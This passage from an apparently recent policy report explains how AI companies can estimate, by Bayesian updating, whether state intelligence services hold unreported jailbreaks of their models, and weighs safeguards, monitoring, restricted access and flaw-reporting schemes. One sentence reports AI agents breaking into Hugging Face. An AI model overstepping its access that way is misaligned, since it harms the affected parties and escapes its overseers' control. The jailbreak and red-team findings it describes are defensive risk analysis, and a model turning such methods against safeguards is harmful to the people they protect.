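2. **Ask how likely the finding was in each case.** If the service already had a jailbreak, the model is probably fairly weak, and outside testers would often succeed too. The company puts their chance at 60%. If the service had searched and failed, their success would be more surprising, and the company puts it at 10%. The finding was therefore six times likelier in the first case.
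3. **Revise.** The company multiplies the prior odds by six. Odds of 1 to 1 become 6 to 1, or 86%.
4. **Decide.** The company checks whether 86% calls for anything that 50% did not.

In general:

new odds = old odds × P(finding, if the state had an attack) / P(finding, if it had none)

The second step is the hardest. A company with good records could use its own best red team as a stand-in for the state. Suppose that team has broken ten earlier versions of the company's models and failed on ten others, while outsiders broke six of the first ten and one of the second. Dividing 60% by 10% gives the ratio of six. With so few cases, the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to about 40, so the company should repeat the calculation with other values. A ratio of 2 raises an initial estimate of 50% to 67%, and a ratio of 20 raises it to 95%.

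The ratio also depends on why the state might lack a jailbreak. If the reason is that its intelligence service has never looked for one, the testers' success is little evidence of whether the state has one, so the ratio is close to 1.

The same finding changes a high estimate much less than a moderate one. At 90%, the prior odds are 9 to 1 and the new odds 54 to 1, or 98%. The table applies the ratio of six to three kinds of attacker, then shows what happens if the testers publish the working jailbreak:

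| Who might have a jailbreak | Before | After the private report | After full publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leading intelligence service | 90% | 98% | Nearly 100% |
| A weaker state's service | 50% | 86% | Nearly 100% |
| A criminal group | 10% | 40% | Nearly 100% |

The last column assumes that all three actors follow the field and that the company has not yet fixed the jailbreak. Publication barely changes the company's estimate for the leading service, which the company already thought very likely to have a jailbreak. But it gives the criminal group a jailbreak that the group probably lacked. A public jailbreak should therefore often change a company's estimate for weaker actors more than for top states.

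Failed tests should also count. By the same assumptions, outside testers had a 40% chance of failing if the service had a jailbreak and a 90% chance if it did not. A failure should lower a 50% estimate that a jailbreak exists to 31%, and a 90% estimate to 80%. A company that raises its estimate after every success and ignores every failure will end up near 100% whether or not a jailbreak exists.

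For the last step, the company needs to know at what probability it would act. A safeguard is worth its cost c if

p × h × r > c

where p is the probability that the attacker has a jailbreak and uses it, h is the harm this would do, and r is the share of the harm that the safeguard prevents. If a safeguard costs $2 million and would halve a harm of $20 million, the company should buy it whenever p is above 20%. Suppose for simplicity that whoever has a jailbreak uses it. Moving from 50% to 86%, or from 90% to 98%, then changes nothing, because the company should have bought the safeguard already. Moving from 10% to 40% does change the decision. Harms on the scale of a pandemic are much harder to price, but even a rough threshold shows which estimates are worth refining.

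### Choosing a response

It is better to block the whole class of attack than only the reported prompt, which is easiest but does little against a state that can write a variant. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. To test whether a fix is that broad, a company can have one team build variants and withhold half of them from the engineers who train the classifier. If the classifier stops the variants the engineers saw but not the others, the fix is too narrow. OpenAI retests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and also runs new automated attacks, because old jailbreaks alone cannot show whether new ones will work.

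A company that puts the chance of a secret jailbreak at 90% should plan as though one exists. It can rehearse by giving a red team a working jailbreak that the monitoring staff have not seen and timing how long the staff take to notice it. It also needs people ready to respond. OpenAI planned to have a team investigate newly reported jailbreaks of Astra around the clock. In 2024, Anthropic planned to change a model's instructions whenever it could not fix a jailbreak immediately.

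The company can also limit how much an attacker gains from one successful jailbreak. If an operation takes 100 answers and each has a 3% chance of getting the account closed, the operator has only about a 5% chance of finishing on one account. A real operator would have spare accounts, so monitoring has to connect requests across conversations and accounts. OpenAI has widened the context it monitors for high-risk users, partly for this reason.

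Restricting access keeps the riskiest abilities away from most attackers without requiring a perfect classifier. OpenAI gave Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities to a small group of testers first and planned to extend them to defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Google went further and decided in September to withhold Gemini 4 Argon from the public for the time being, according to AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Restricted access gives a state a reason to attack the trusted users, so they need good security.

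Delay gives a company time to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI postponed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks, and resumed one large training run only on August 28. On November 30, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Both companies were worried about more than foreign jailbreakers. Delaying a release doesn't prevent theft, because the weights already exist, so OpenAI encrypts saved copies of Astra and isolates the systems it uses to develop the model.

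Finally, a company can accept the risk. This is sensible when a state gains little beyond what free models offer, or when the only effective safeguard would ruin the product. But someone should have to take responsibility for that decision. Anthropic's policy requires regular reports on the risk that remains after safeguards and on why the benefits justify it. If the argument relies heavily on other companies' models being just as dangerous, Anthropic's board and an independent trust must also approve.

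### The cost of being wrong

Overestimating state adversaries hurts legitimate users first. Suppose a model gets 10 million requests a day, 100 of them from state operators. A classifier that catches 90% of the hostile requests and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest stops 90 hostile requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Many of those will come from defenders, whose work looks much like an attacker's. OpenAI conceded before Astra's launch that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

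Close monitoring is expensive too. OpenAI introduced monitoring for its most capable models after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reported that this adds roughly 20% to the computing the models need. The monitoring is mainly meant to detect misbehaviour by the models, but a company that wanted to examine every suspected state operator as closely would face similar costs. In the worst case, a product becomes unavailable, as Fable 5 did in June.

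The harm from underestimating states comes later, and the company may never see it. A state that jailbreaks a model with Critical cyber abilities could use it to build a collection of zero-days, which it would keep after the company fixed the jailbreak. If the company never learns that the zero-days came from its model, it will not count them when it reviews its decisions. Meanwhile, customers complain about blocked requests every day, which creates steady pressure to relax the safeguards.

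When a company has low confidence in its estimate of what state adversaries can do, it should prefer measures it can reverse. It can tighten monitoring or require an identity check for one risky ability this week, then undo the change next month if the estimate falls. Release is harder to undo, because withdrawing a model does not recover what users have already extracted from it.

### Proposals for better evidence

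CNAS wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the NSA to meet model providers every month and review whether attackers or defenders currently have the advantage. The two agencies would also run a permanent process for jailbreak incidents. They would rate reported attacks, share the results across the government and decide when the public can learn of them. Depending on the rating, the response could range from a patch to identity checks to closing public access. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their defences.

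The permanent process would probably be more useful than the meetings. In June, the government acted on the Fable 5 jailbreak within a day, too fast for a monthly meeting to help. The meetings could still give companies better figures for the second step of the update, such as how often skilled teams succeed where outsiders fail. But companies may be reluctant to describe their weaknesses in front of competitors, and the NSA has its own interest in jailbreaks, which could help it spy on people who use AI.

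Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house for reports of AI flaws. It would accept reports all year from people whose identity it had checked, and grade the reports by a common standard. It would warn every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, and give the companies a limited time to fix the flaws. Afterwards it would help the people who found the flaws to publish, pay them from a fund that companies contribute to, and release statistics. They model it on CERT/CC, a centre at the Software Engineering Institute that has coordinated fixes for software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, although companies do not have to respond.

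The statistics would help estimate the hidden stock of jailbreaks, especially if the clearing house also counted how often two finders reported the same one. But its files would be among the most attractive targets for any intelligence service, because a break-in could reveal unfixed jailbreaks for every major model at once. The clearing house would need security close to that of the companies, and should delete working prompts once it no longer needs them. It would also have to decide which governments to warn. China's rule on reporting software flaws shows why a developer might not want a foreign country's intelligence agencies to get early notice.

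Sharing between companies could expand soonest, because members of the Frontier Model Forum already have an agreement to do it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want members to routinely exchange jailbreaks and training data for classifiers, and to publish how much they use the agreement. They also want non-disclosure agreements to let people who find jailbreaks warn governments and other affected companies. A company that learns of a jailbreak for a competitor's model can test it on its own models the same day. The main weakness is that developers outside the Forum get no warning, and a state can turn to their models instead.

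Companies should start with this exchange and build the clearing house as they learn what to count. Neither is likely to produce direct evidence of what a state knows, which only governments are well placed to collect.

### What classified knowledge could add

An intelligence agency might know from an intercepted message or a human source that a foreign service has a jailbreaking team, how many people work in it and which models it attacks. One good report of this kind could outweigh everything a company infers from public jailbreaks. The agency may also have tried to jailbreak the same models itself. Its results would be a much better guide to how a state team performs than the number of hours bounty hunters need.

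Intelligence agencies may not tell companies what they know about state adversaries' techniques, for several reasons. If a company suddenly blocks a technique that only one foreign team knows, that team will suspect a leak, which can expose the agency's source. Most engineers lack security clearances, and those who have them cannot explain to uncleared colleagues why a safeguard must change. An agency that uses a jailbreak for its own spying may not want the company to fix it. Relations between a company and the government can also be poor, as Anthropic's were in June.

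A company can ask for a version of the report that leaves out sources and methods, which agencies sometimes write so that more people can read it. The company could also give officials its own estimates and ask only whether each figure is too high, too low or about right. Even these answers reveal something, and the company cannot check them. It should treat them as one piece of evidence and ask how confident the officials are, since agencies with access to secrets have been badly wrong before.

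### Signs of a bad revision

A reviewer who reads a company's old estimates in order can often tell whether the company has revised them properly. These are bad signs:

- The estimate changes only after press coverage. Quiet test results, including failures, should change it too.
- It only ever rises. If the prior estimates were sensible, some findings should have lowered them.
- The company counts one jailbreak several times because several outlets reported it.
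- A single figure covers all states, although their skills and needs differ widely.
- The company drops a kind of attacker from the threat model just before it would have had to defend against that attacker, without new evidence.
- No decision would change if the figure were 30% or 90%.
- Nobody has scored the old estimates.

The company's estimates of what a state can do are difficult to score because it seldom learns the truth. It can score related forecasts instead. Suppose it gives an 80% chance that outside testers will report a universal jailbreak within a month of launch. The Brier score, a standard measure, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If testers report a universal jailbreak in that month, the score is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04. Otherwise it is 0.64. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores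 0.25. A company that averages worse than 0.25 on what testers will find should have little confidence in its estimates of what states can do.

### A model one-page estimate

The example below is for an invented company. The testers reported their jailbreak privately, and the company has since fixed it.

**Unreported universal cyber jailbreaks, model version 4. Estimate of December 1, 2026.**

| Who | Had one before the report: old estimate | Had one before the report: new estimate | Has one that works today | Will use one on the company's service by June 1 | Confidence |
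|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one leading intelligence service | 90% | 98% | 85% | 35% | Moderate |
| At least one weaker state's service | 50% | 86% | 55% | 30% | Low |
| At least one criminal group | 10% | 40% | 15% | 10% | Low |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| New evidence | Four outside testers found a universal jailbreak in about 20 hours and reported it on November 12. The company reproduced it the next day and installed a fix for the whole class on November 19. |
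| Reasoning | The finding was about six times likelier if an attacker already had a jailbreak. With a ratio of 2, the new estimates would be 95%, 67% and 18%. |
| Weakest assumption | The company's own red team is a fair stand-in for a state's. |
| What a state would gain | Faster exploit development. Free models already match version 4 at finding simple flaws. |
| Decision | Limit exploit development to verified defenders. Link monitoring across accounts. Accept the remaining risk for ordinary coding. The head of safeguards signs. |
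| Raise the estimate if | Testers break the fixed version within 20 hours, or investigators catch a state using a jailbreak that nobody had reported. |
| Lower it if | A skilled team spends 500 hours on the fixed version and finds nothing. |
| Review at once if | Someone publishes the technique, the company changes the model or its safeguards, or a free model matches version 4 at building exploits. |
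| Review in any case | March 1, 2027. |
| Forecast to score on that date | 70% that outside testers will have reported another universal jailbreak. |
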